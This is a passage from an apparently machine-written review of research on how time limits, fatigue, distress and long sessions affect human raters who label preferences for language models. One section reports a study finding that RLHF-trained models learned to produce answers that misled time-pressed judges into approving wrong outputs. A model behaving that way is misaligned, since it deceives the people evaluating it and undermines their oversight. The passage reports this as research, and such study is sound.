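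Some evidence suggests that people label close pairs of language-model responses less reliably even without time pressure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better". Some of the changed judgments may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response, so these figures don't directly show how often preferences reversed.

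None of this tests the model on a task that takes minutes. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only for choices that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average and have a single stage, which excludes reasoning. The time limit may be too strict, since *Experimental validation of the diffusion model* (2017) reports three experiments with choices lasting several seconds, in which changing the difficulty or the instructions affected the expected parts of the model. But the eight-minute comparison described earlier takes about a hundred times as long as a five-second choice, and it has several stages.

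The stages matter because evidence about a long response doesn't arrive at a steady rate. A rater might lean toward the better-written response for six minutes, then look up the toxic dose of chocolate and find that the response's figure is wrong by a factor of ten. That error should decide the comparison. The diminishing returns in the first table would not hold here, since the seventh minute is worth more than the six before it, and a six-minute limit would do more harm than the formulas predict.

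Raters also need time to read before they can weigh everything. The model includes a separate "non-decision time" for taking in the options, and Sawarni and colleagues note that for language it may depend on the text. The two 500-word responses in the earlier example take about 4.2 minutes to read, so cutting the time limit from six minutes to five would reduce the time left for checking and deciding from 108 seconds to 48. In practice, raters form opinions as they read, so reading and deciding overlap, but a slightly shorter limit can still greatly reduce the time for thinking unless the rater reads less.

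### Satisficing and the cues raters use

A rater who reads less needs some other basis for her choice. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), Jon Krosnick proposed that when a good answer takes a lot of mental effort, some survey respondents search their memory incompletely or in a biased way, and others skip the search altogether. He called this satisficing. The equivalents in rating would be skimming both responses and choosing the one that looks more thorough, or clicking the left-hand response every time.

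Skimming is harder to deal with than guessing because it can produce systematic error. A rater can see length, confident wording and tidy headings before she has checked any claims. If those cues are her only evidence, the drift is toward the better-looking response, and spending longer on them will only make her choose it more consistently.

Cues can cause errors even when the rater goes on to weigh the content. Suppose the longer response is worse, with a drift of 0.5 against it, but its length gives the rater an initial leaning, so her total starts 0.5 units toward it instead of at zero. She wrongly chooses the longer response 21% of the time with a boundary of 2 and 54% of the time with a boundary of 1. With the lower boundary, the hurried rater starts halfway to the wrong choice and often reaches it before the content can outweigh her initial leaning.

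Judging presentation seems to take less time than judging substance. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally spent longer on questions about the quality of the information, including its accuracy, than on questions about presentation. However, accuracy was one of the quicker questions about quality, and raters had to point out specific problems when they gave low marks, which may have added to the time.

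Of the cues examined in these studies, confident wording has the clearest experimental support. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated responses and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, and overall preference scores underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

The evidence on length is more mixed. Raters who prefer longer responses aren't always taking a shortcut. Good legal work often depends on edge cases and detail, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out, and those take more words. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no reliable preference for length among people comparing answers in SciArena, a collection of judgements about scientific questions, although every AI judge in the study had a length bias on the same data. Across the study's data,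 people tended to prefer answers with fewer but more diverse citations, whereas raters who simply rewarded whatever looked most thorough would probably have preferred more citations.

These studies didn't compare hurried raters with unhurried ones, so they can't establish that haste increases a cue's influence. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) provides more direct evidence, though from a different task. People who had an AI system's advice over-relied on it more often when they were short of time.

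## What happens when judging time is limited

The drift-diffusion model predicts that people judge less accurately when they have less time. One set of crowdsourcing experiments seems to contradict this. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that people judged search results better with a time limit than without one, and best with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

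### Judging search results

In experiments described in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, workers on CrowdFlower read a description of what somebody was searching for, then rated the relevance of eight documents on a four-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with labels that master's students had given the same documents years earlier. With no time limit, the median judgement took 13 seconds. The majority vote of five workers agreed with the students' labels with a kappa of 0.50 for workers in the United States and 0.47 for workers in India.

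The researchers then tried two kinds of time limit. In one experiment, the document disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds, but workers could answer sooner. Kappa ranged only from 0.47 to 0.50 across both countries and both limits. In another, the document stayed on screen for a fixed time, and workers could not answer until that time was up. When the fixed time was 30 seconds, kappa was 0.61 in the United States and 0.50 in India.

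Workers in that experiment therefore had to spend exactly 30 seconds on each judgement, more than twice as long as the typical worker had chosen to spend, so most of them had to slow down. The improvement is better evidence for making workers look longer than for putting them under pressure. The fixed limit also took more time overall, since judgements without a limit averaged about 25 seconds (a few slow ones pulled the average well above the median).

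The thesis also measures agreement with a second set of labels, the official yes-or-no judgements from TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. When majority votes are used both with and without a time limit, the 15-second limit raised kappa with these labels from 0.34 to 0.38 in the United States and lowered it from 0.36 to 0.35 in India. The thesis reports that the flexible limits improved agreement, but it appears to compare majority votes under the limit with individual judgements made without one.

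A fixed display might help for several reasons. A worker who earns a set amount per task gains nothing by deciding in four seconds if she has to wait for the other 26. The end of the display may also stop her from switching to another browser tab. When there was no limit, agreement was highest for judgements that took roughly 5 to 50 seconds. Slower judgements could have come from distracted workers or hard documents. Impatient workers might also have avoided a task that made them wait, leaving the researchers with a more patient group.

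The exact figure of 25 to 30 seconds is less certain than the general result. Kappa for American workers was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, which looks more like noise than a smooth peak. The researchers also held total viewing time constant, so longer display times meant fewer workers per document. When they used three workers at every display time, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then leveled off. Maddalena reports the peaks as statistically significant. But if this experiment used the same 40 documents as the first, a kappa near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1, which is roughly as large as the improvement among American workers.

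Very short limits somewhat reduced agreement. In a further experiment, each worker saw two documents for up to 30 seconds each, then two for 15, two for 7 and two for 3. From the longest limit to the shortest, kappa was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 in the United States, and 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35 in India. Three seconds was too short in both countries, while seven seconds clearly lowered kappa only in India. The limits always came in the same order, so workers were still learning the task when they had the most time, which probably explains why kappa was lower at 30 seconds than at 15.

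A later experiment, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), gave 60 people 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge either full documents or short summaries. The 15-second limit made them faster without significantly reducing quality. However, a study of this size could miss a small loss in quality, and no group worked without a time limit. Participants found it easiest to judge summaries with 60 seconds for each.

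Workers who take more time can still be inaccurate. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) paid 120 workers $4 each to judge 30 documents, with no time limit. Those who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds per document, all had accuracy below 80%. Most who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds had accuracy between 60% and 100%.

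These results offer little guidance on how to set a timer for preference labels, because judging relevance is a much smaller job. A worker can often judge relevance by finding one passage on the topic, but a rater comparing two responses has to weigh both as a whole, and a serious error could be in any sentence. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to deliberately difficult queries. That is 32 times the median for a search result, about 14 times the 30-second limit, and fairly close to the eight minutes estimated earlier for a careful comparison.

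### Answering questions about long texts

The clearest evidence that a tight time limit can hurt judgment comes from a reading test. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, one passage takes about 16 minutes to read.

The same pool of 45 screened crowd workers answered the questions in two ways. In the timed version, workers could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to choose. They got 48.2% of these questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the untimed version, they read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which took most of an hour, and 91.2% of their answers matched the reference answers.

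The untimed workers had an advantage, because their own answers helped determine the reference answers. So the researchers also gave a sample of 367 questions to new workers who had not contributed to them. The majority vote of three new workers was right 93.5% of the time. In the timed version, the majority vote of five workers was right on only about half the questions, so combining several workers' answers did not make up for the lack of time.

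The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The people who wrote the questions earned a $1.20 bonus for each one that most timed workers missed and most untimed workers got right, which encouraged them to write questions that are hard to answer by skimming. The researchers also added some easy questions, such as who spoke a particular line, which a worker could answer by searching for the quotation. Timed workers got 83.8% of those right.

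Timed accuracy also improved with practice, rising from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were being paid to stump the workers. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better ways of searching. If the same is true of rating, a time limit that is long enough for an experienced rater may be far too short for a new one.

When a rater checks a chatbot's summary of a long report, the type of error is likely to matter as much as the amount of time. She can search for a wrong date or a misquoted figure in 40 seconds. If the summary gets every figure right but misses the report's main point, she is much less likely to notice without reading the report. A reward model trained on labels made under a tight time limit could therefore penalize the first kind of error more reliably than the second. This is an inference from the reading test, since nobody has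 tried it with preference labels.

Small changes to a tight time limit may make little difference. In pilot tests for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds had virtually no effect on performance. Even 120 seconds may have been too short to read the passage properly, so people may have spent the extra minute skimming.

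### Weighing several sources

Some rating tasks involve comparing claims from several documents. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a similar task with 393 people in the United States. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents, including a government brochure, a leaked company estimate and an activist pamphlet, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

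The researchers randomly assigned people a time limit of 10 or 30 minutes. In pilot tests without a limit, people had averaged 20 minutes. The researchers also varied when people could use an AI chatbot: at the start, throughout, near the end or never. After writing the essay, participants rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position on the offer.

More time improved these ratings. Among people with no chatbot, the share of correct ratings rose from 36.9% with 10 minutes to 45.3% with 30. The other three groups gained between 5 and 9 points. The overall effect of time was statistically significant (F(1, 381) = 23.29, p < 0.001) but moderate, explaining about 6% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Even the people with 30 minutes were wrong more often than right. Documents that a participant hadn't read counted as wrong, so part of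 the gain may come from reading more documents rather than judging each one better.

Time made a bigger difference to the essays. Without a chatbot, more time raised the average score from 2.75 to 5.76, mostly because people found more valid arguments. With a chatbot available throughout, the average rose only from 3.49 to 4.71. Having AI help from the start seemed to partly make up for having less time, but people who had it gained less from extra time. If raters behave similarly, longer deadlines may help them less if they already rely on a chatbot.

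More time did not make people more even-handed. Among those without a chatbot, the average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer grew from 2.49 to 4.41. The total number of arguments grew almost in proportion, from 3.03 to 5.12, so the essays stayed about as one-sided.

### Judging a model before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to real model training. The researchers trained models with RLHF and had people judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

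For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question. They saw a passage from the QuALITY dataset, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, then decided which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write tests. Judges in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions. The table shows how often they were wrong.

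| Task | Reward during training | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 3 minutes | Reward model trained on preferences from ChatbotArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, 3 minutes | Reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, made without a time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

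An error rate of 48.2% is barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Training barely improved the outputs' accuracy, but the share that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training on ChatbotArena preferences, judges accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The judges also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and their average time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds out of a possible 600.

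These times also suggest that the limits were tight. In three minutes, someone reading at average speed gets through less than a fifth of a typical passage. But everyone in the study judged under a time limit, so there is no way to tell how much of the error time pressure caused.

The QuALITY results don't show that the time limit caused most of the 40.8% error before training in Wen and colleagues' study. QuALITY's untimed workers were wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were different people doing a different task. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, after a model had argued for one of them.

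The increase in errors after training is even harder to attribute. If judges with unlimited time would have been wrong 15% of the time both before and after training, then training made the outputs more misleading only to people in a hurry. If their error rate would have risen from 15% to 25%, then training also made the outputs more misleading to careful readers. The published results are compatible with both possibilities. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to a three-minute limit or no limit, and have both groups judge outputs from before and after training.

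The reward model in the second row of the table was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, yet it led to the largest rise in error. The problem can therefore appear without rushed training labels, though the people who later judged the outputs did have a time limit.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to different time limits. The reading and essay experiments are still the best available evidence on how time limits affect people working through long texts.

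### Judging without a limit

Raters may work carelessly even without a time limit. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge AI-written answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, with no time limit. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the final conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged.

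People spotted an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The researchers suggest that errors may be easiest to spot in medium-length answers, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%), and only two or three of the seven wrong answers fell into each length group, so one unusually hard question could have produced the whole pattern. The longest answer had only 150 words, which takes about 40 seconds to read, so the study provides little evidence about responses of 500 words or more.

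Still, well-paid people with no deadline missed surprisingly many errors in these short texts. Some participants noticed that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, but others seem to have found the reasoning convincing and accepted whatever conclusion followed, so more time might not have helped them.

### How tight the limit is

Most of these results are consistent with each other if we compare each time limit with how long people take without one. For the reading test, the table uses the estimated time to read one passage because the untimed workers answered 20 questions at once.

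| Task | Usual time | Time allowed | Allowed ÷ usual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 16 minutes | 45 seconds | 0.05 | 48% correct, against 91% untimed |
| Search relevance | 13 seconds | Up to 3 seconds | 0.2 | Kappa 0.08 to 0.13 lower than with 15 seconds |
| Essay from seven documents | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 37% of source ratings correct, against 45% with 30 minutes (no chatbot) |
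| Search relevance | 13 seconds | Up to 15 seconds | 1.2 | About the same as with no limit |
| Search relevance | 13 seconds | Exactly 30 seconds | 2.3 | Kappa 0.03 to 0.11 higher than with no limit |

People judged less accurately when the limit was well below the time they usually took. A limit near the usual time changed little, and forcing people to take longer may have helped. This pattern was found after the fact in a handful of very different tasks, and it has exceptions. For example, American workers judging search results did about as well with seven seconds, roughly half the usual time, as with 15. The usual time is also just the time people choose to spend, which may be too little, as the planted errors showed.

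An average can also hide how long the hard items take. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a sensible way around this. The researchers timed strong judges in a pilot, found the time within which three-quarters of judgements were finished for each of the task's two stages, and added the two times together. This gave a limit of five minutes, which was enough for most of the slower judgements.

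The raters who took 419 seconds to compare two long responses would have 43% of their usual time with a three-minute timer, 72% with a five-minute timer, and more than twice their usual time with a 15-minute timer. If the pattern holds for preference labels, a three-minute limit would probably make those raters less accurate, a five-minute limit might, and a 15-minute limit probably would not.

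## What changes over a long session of rating

A rater with plenty of time for each task may still judge the hundredth differently from the first. The largest study of such changes comes from Microsoft. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analyzed several hundred thousand ratings of how well web pages answered queries on Bing, the company's search engine. Microsoft had collected these from paid raters as a routine part of evaluating Bing, so the data come from ordinary working sessions, not from an experiment designed to tire people out.

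### Drift within a session

Bing's raters gave each page one of five grades, from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They defined a session as a series of ratings by one person with no break longer than an hour. Raters saw pages in random order, so the pages late in a session should have been about as good as the early ones. Scores nevertheless rose by an average of 1.09 points per hour. Adjacent grades are 25 points apart, so the rise after an hour is equivalent to raising about one page in 23 by one grade.

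Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each rating took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. The researchers also found that scores rose by 0.013 points per rating, which together with the hourly figure implies about 84 ratings an hour, or 43 seconds each. The speedup can't continue for long, because a rater who started at 43 seconds and kept speeding up at that rate would reach zero after about 270 ratings.

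Thomas and colleagues think mental fatigue is the most likely cause of the drift. Raters have to look for several qualities in a page, such as expertise and suitability for the user's location, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. The rating screen may also have made the higher grades easier to click. Pay probably doesn't explain the drift, because Microsoft paid these raters by the hour. It also had them read tens of pages of guidelines, tested them before they started and audited their work. The researchers expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to hurry.

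This analysis had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it can't show that late ratings were less accurate. Scores would also rise if raters started out too harsh and then relaxed. The drift is small compared with the differences between raters. After allowing for the drift, the middle half of raters still spanned 13 points in how generously they scored.

How much a long session affects feedback for language models depends on how raters judge the responses. If they score responses one at a time and grow more lenient, later responses get higher scores. In a side-by-side comparison, the extra leniency applies to both responses and mostly cancels out, but the effect of skipped checks doesn't. A tired rater who assumes that both responses are accurate will miss a factual error that should have decided the comparison.

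Two other changes in Bing's data probably have little to do with fatigue. A rater's second grade in a session was more likely than later grades to match the first, though this effect faded after about ten ratings. Raters also scored a website's pages about half a point higher each time they saw that site again. A study that simply compared the first few ratings of a session with the last few would mix these effects with fatigue.

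### The hour of the day

Time of day made a bigger difference to scores than an extra hour of work. Average scores at different times ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. They were much lower between 2 and 6 a.m., and higher in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for which rater gave each score, so it doesn't only reflect different people working at night.

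When Microsoft compares two versions of Bing, the difference is usually at most a few points, while the gap between the best and worst hours is 6.5 points. If raters scored the old version's results before dawn and the new version's after lunch, the new version could look better even if it was slightly worse. This could easily happen by accident because the old version's pages may already have scores when the new version's arrive. Thomas and colleagues recommend sending out the work for all versions at the same time and having raters judge some pages more than once to see how much the scores vary. The same advice would apply to developers who have raters score each chatbot's responses separately.

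The drift within a session also depended on the time of day. Scores rose as people worked longer during the day, especially near the start and end of normal working hours, but fell the longer they worked at night. The average of 1.09 points per hour therefore combines drifts in opposite directions, and subtracting a fixed amount for each hour worked would make some scores less accurate. The fall at night also means that tiredness doesn't simply make people generous. The researchers suggest that mood may play a part, since other studies have found that people smile less when they are awake overnight.

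### Workers who stay accurate for months

Long-term data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, seem to show the opposite. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 2016) studied workers who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. They focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, each taking three or four minutes and containing several descriptions, questions or checks. The table compares these workers' average accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job, which often lasted weeks.

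| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues concluded that long-term workers showed no significant fatigue. The quality of a worker's early tasks also predicted their later quality fairly well. For workers who wrote questions and answers, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last 10% of tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

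These results are compatible with Bing's, because Thomas and colleagues followed people through a session, while Hata and colleagues followed them from their first task to their last. A worker's last tasks could have come at the start of a morning, so she might tire every afternoon without her accuracy falling from month to month.

The workers could also stop whenever they liked, and they had two and a half hours to finish a four-minute description task. Suppose 100 workers start at 90% accuracy, and half would slip to 80% after three hours. If those 50 stop when they feel tired, the accuracy of the remaining work stays at 90%, but if a fixed shift keeps everyone working, the average falls to 85%. Letting workers stop can therefore hide fatigue that would show up in a fixed shift. Restricting the analysis to workers with at least 100 tasks makes this more likely, because it leaves out people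 who got bored and quit early.

Hata and colleagues tested a related explanation, that workers do only enough to get their work accepted. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to an acceptance standard of 70% or 96% accuracy on questions with known answers, and showed some of them their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group. When workers could see both their score and the 96% standard, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below it. Workers given the 70% standard mostly carried on and did not become careless. People who couldn't meet the strict standard left instead of trying harder, which again kept the quality of the remaining work steady.

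Both ways of measuring accuracy would miss some loss of effort. In the experiment, the known answers were deliberately obvious, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress, so a tired worker could still get them right. In the image descriptions, a bored worker could write something true of almost any picture. The share of distinct word pairs in the descriptions fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, and the researchers judged that about 7% of these workers were satisficing by repeating generic phrases. A preference rater could do the same by giving "more detailed and better organized" as the reason for every choice.

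### Telling practice from fatigue

The workers who checked questions and answers got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per check to under 3.4, while their agreement with the majority stayed about the same. This looks like the effect of practice, because most of the speedup came early before leveling off, as usually happens when people learn a skill. Bing's raters also got faster, but Thomas and colleagues attribute this to less effort per page, because the scores converged at the same time. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they had no measure of accuracy to support it.

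The time spent on each task isn't enough to tell whether a rater is tired. Raters can speed up through practice or by cutting corners, and a tired rater may instead slow down because she keeps losing her place. More informative measurements include accuracy on gold items, which are tasks with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones.

| Measurement | Expected from practice | Expected from fatigue |
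|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold items late in a session | Steady or higher | Lower |
| The same pair judged early and late in a session | Late label at least as close to a careful judgement | Late label further from it |
| First hour after a night's rest | Still fast, with no loss of accuracy | More accurate than the end of the previous session |

Steady accuracy within a session doesn't rule out fatigue, because a new rater may learn enough to make up for getting tired. Comparing her accuracy after a night's rest helps separate the two, since she keeps most of what she has learned but is no longer tired. The gold items also need to be difficult enough to reveal a decline, because in the drift-diffusion model described earlier, requiring less evidence reduces accuracy most on close pairs and hardly at all on obvious ones. The order of tasks has to be random, or harder pairs may happen to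 come late in the day.

### Small studies since 2024

Recent work is more closely related to language models, but none of it includes all these measurements. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives the only hourly rates of decline here for preference labels on language-model responses. Fifteen professional raters worked in three groups of five. One group made a simple choice between two responses, one used a five-point scale, and one used sliders that let raters express uncertainty. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour with simple choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

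Du doesn't define the quality measure or report how long the sessions lasted. If the measure was agreement, which averaged 0.67 for simple choices, a steady fall of 0.08 per hour would reduce it to nearly zero over an eight-hour day. That seems far too steep, so either the decline levels off or the measure is something else. With five people in each group, one or two who tired easily could also account for much of the difference between formats. These figures are too uncertain to use in planning raters' shifts.

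Henley and Piorkowski (2024) offer even weaker evidence of fatigue. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, they had ten technology company employees label chatbot conversations in two 25-minute blocks, one with a spreadsheet and the other with a new labeling tool. Their conclusion mentions signs of fatigue after an hour, but they report no measurements of it, and the labeling took only 50 minutes in total. Everyone completed more labels in the second block, which the researchers attribute to learning.

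In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and more than half of that drop came between the fourth and fifth batches.

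The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest in two of the three students. But careful raters produce runs too. About 43% of the final labels were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and labels in those proportions, placed in random order, have an average run of about 1.6. If a student's labels were 50% neutral, 45% negative and 5% positive, the average would be 1.8 even if the student rated every tweet carefully. So the longer runs could partly reflect a different mix of tweets, or a student who had become reluctant to call anything positive.

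Speed didn't predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. This is good evidence against judging labels by speed alone, at least for short texts that take seconds to read. With longer texts, speed can still show that a rater hasn't read them, since nine seconds isn't enough time to read two 500-word responses.

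The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and judge borderline cases by similar standards. The students may also have sat together and talked, although the software hid their labels from one another. The early batches, which had the shortest gaps, also came soon after the students had discussed their disagreements in training.

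The academic calendar may also explain the decline. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the last one stretched over a month as the end of the semester approached. The students may have been tired, had less time for labeling, or forgotten some of the guidelines between sessions. With only three people, all at the same university, nobody can separate these causes. Kappa across all the batches was still a respectable 0.76, which shows that an overall figure can hide a decline.

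### Whether distress shifts preferences

Some raters spend hours reading about abuse, suicide and violence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing work could change what raters prefer. Distressed raters may favor responses that offer comfort and validation first and advice later. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no evidence that the change has happened to preference raters.

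If they are right, adding more raters wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters are distressed when they make a fraction f of the labels, and distress raises the probability of choosing the more comforting response by δ. The overall probability of choosing it is then

P(comforting response) = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the probability without distress. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions only measures the 53% more precisely.

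Shared conditions also reduce how much a developer can learn from a large workforce. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula from survey research shows that they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the example shows only what could happen.

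Most of the evidence about distress comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where people review harmful material. Preference raters who handle similar material, or who switch between the two kinds of work, could plausibly experience similar strain. The predicted direction of the shift is more speculative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on research suggesting that people in distress seek closeness and reassurance, but an exhausted rater might just as easily lose patience with a long sympathetic response and prefer a more direct one.

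The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing material raters see, the more they prefer responses that validate the user. Testing it requires companies' records of what each rater has seen and chosen. The other predictions concern the trained models. For example, a model affected by this bias should be unusually quick to validate users who write about grief or loneliness, but not those who ask neutral factual questions.

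The audit plan uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model. Software would measure features like how early a response offers validation and how often it suggests professional help. The proposed pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model whose training used preferences from AI-generated ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot can't show whether raters' distress caused any difference it finds. Companies may also have deliberately trained their models to sound warm.

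An incident at Bing comes closest to showing that shared circumstances can shift many raters at once. In April 2021, a quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Thomas and colleagues traced the fall mainly to raters in a few countries, most of which had large populations observing a major religious festival that had just begun. The score returned to normal when Microsoft collected new labels. The researchers suspect that some raters were tired or hungry but never confirmed it, and the incident provides no evidence about distress.

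### Short breaks and task variety

If tiredness is part of the problem, breaks are an obvious remedy. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested them on Mechanical Turk with three kinds of work: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, and identifying the subjects of images. For each kind, 30 workers got short breaks with a comic, 30 got a game in which they could gamble some of their earnings, and 30 got no break. Workers had at least an hour of work available, and the researchers adjusted the pay so that no one lost money because of the breaks.

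The breaks, either a comic or a game, mainly affected how long workers stayed. Both led workers to rate more Wikipedia articles, but only the comic helped with database entries, and the game made workers quit the image task sooner. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that a break works best when it resembles the task, and that the game distracted workers from making quick visual judgements. Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly.

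In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) tested two diversions, a dice game and a story told in installments. The diversions appeared about every ten minutes, and workers could skip them. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper, both increased retention by about 20% on the Wikipedia task, and neither affected accuracy. The same four researchers ran the 2013 study, and the kinds of work and most of the results closely match, so the two studies shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

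De Groot and Gadiraju (2024) ran a larger trial that also focused on keeping people at work. They randomly assigned 680 people to five versions of a monotonous job, some of which gave workers an avatar that evolved as they progressed. They found that evolving avatars that workers could customize can increase retention.

Retention is an awkward measure of whether breaks help. A crowd worker who stays longer may be less bored, but if tired workers normally protect quality by leaving, a break that keeps them working could make the later labels worse. The trials found no significant fall in accuracy, which is mildly reassuring. For a rater on a fixed eight-hour shift, retention matters much less than whether she judges more accurately after a break than she would have without one. These trials were too short, and had too few workers in each group, to show whether she does.

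Bing's data show no sign that switching between kinds of task improves quality, though it may relieve boredom. In a separate analysis of more than 300 million small tasks, Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy on gold items fell by 0.3% for each additional kind of task a worker did in a day. The link may not be causal, since workers may switch because they are struggling or because the system has blocked them from a task for poor work. Many of these workers also switched every few minutes, and a scheduled change after two hours of comparisons might have a different effect.

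Another option is to change the order of tasks within one job. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had 42 people each compare 105 pairs of video clips of a robot moving objects. Some used an ordinary interface, and others used one that highlighted unusual details, ordered the pairs to suit their difficulty and the rater's familiarity with the task, and gave feedback on progress. People using the new interface labeled more consistently and reported less boredom, but they took longer. Because Lyu and colleagues introduced all these features together, the improvement may have come from the highlighted details and the extra time rather than from reduced fatigue.

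## How many responses to show at once

Developers can also change a rater's workload by changing the set size, K, which is the number of responses she sees for each prompt. Most examples so far have involved two, but some projects show four or more and ask the rater to choose the best or rank them all. A larger set produces more preference labels from each prompt, but the rater has more to read and remember before answering.

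### The arithmetic of larger sets

Suppose a prompt takes half a minute to read and each response takes two minutes, which is about right for 480 words. The rater reads the prompt only once, so a set of K responses takes at least

reading time = 0.5 + 2K minutes

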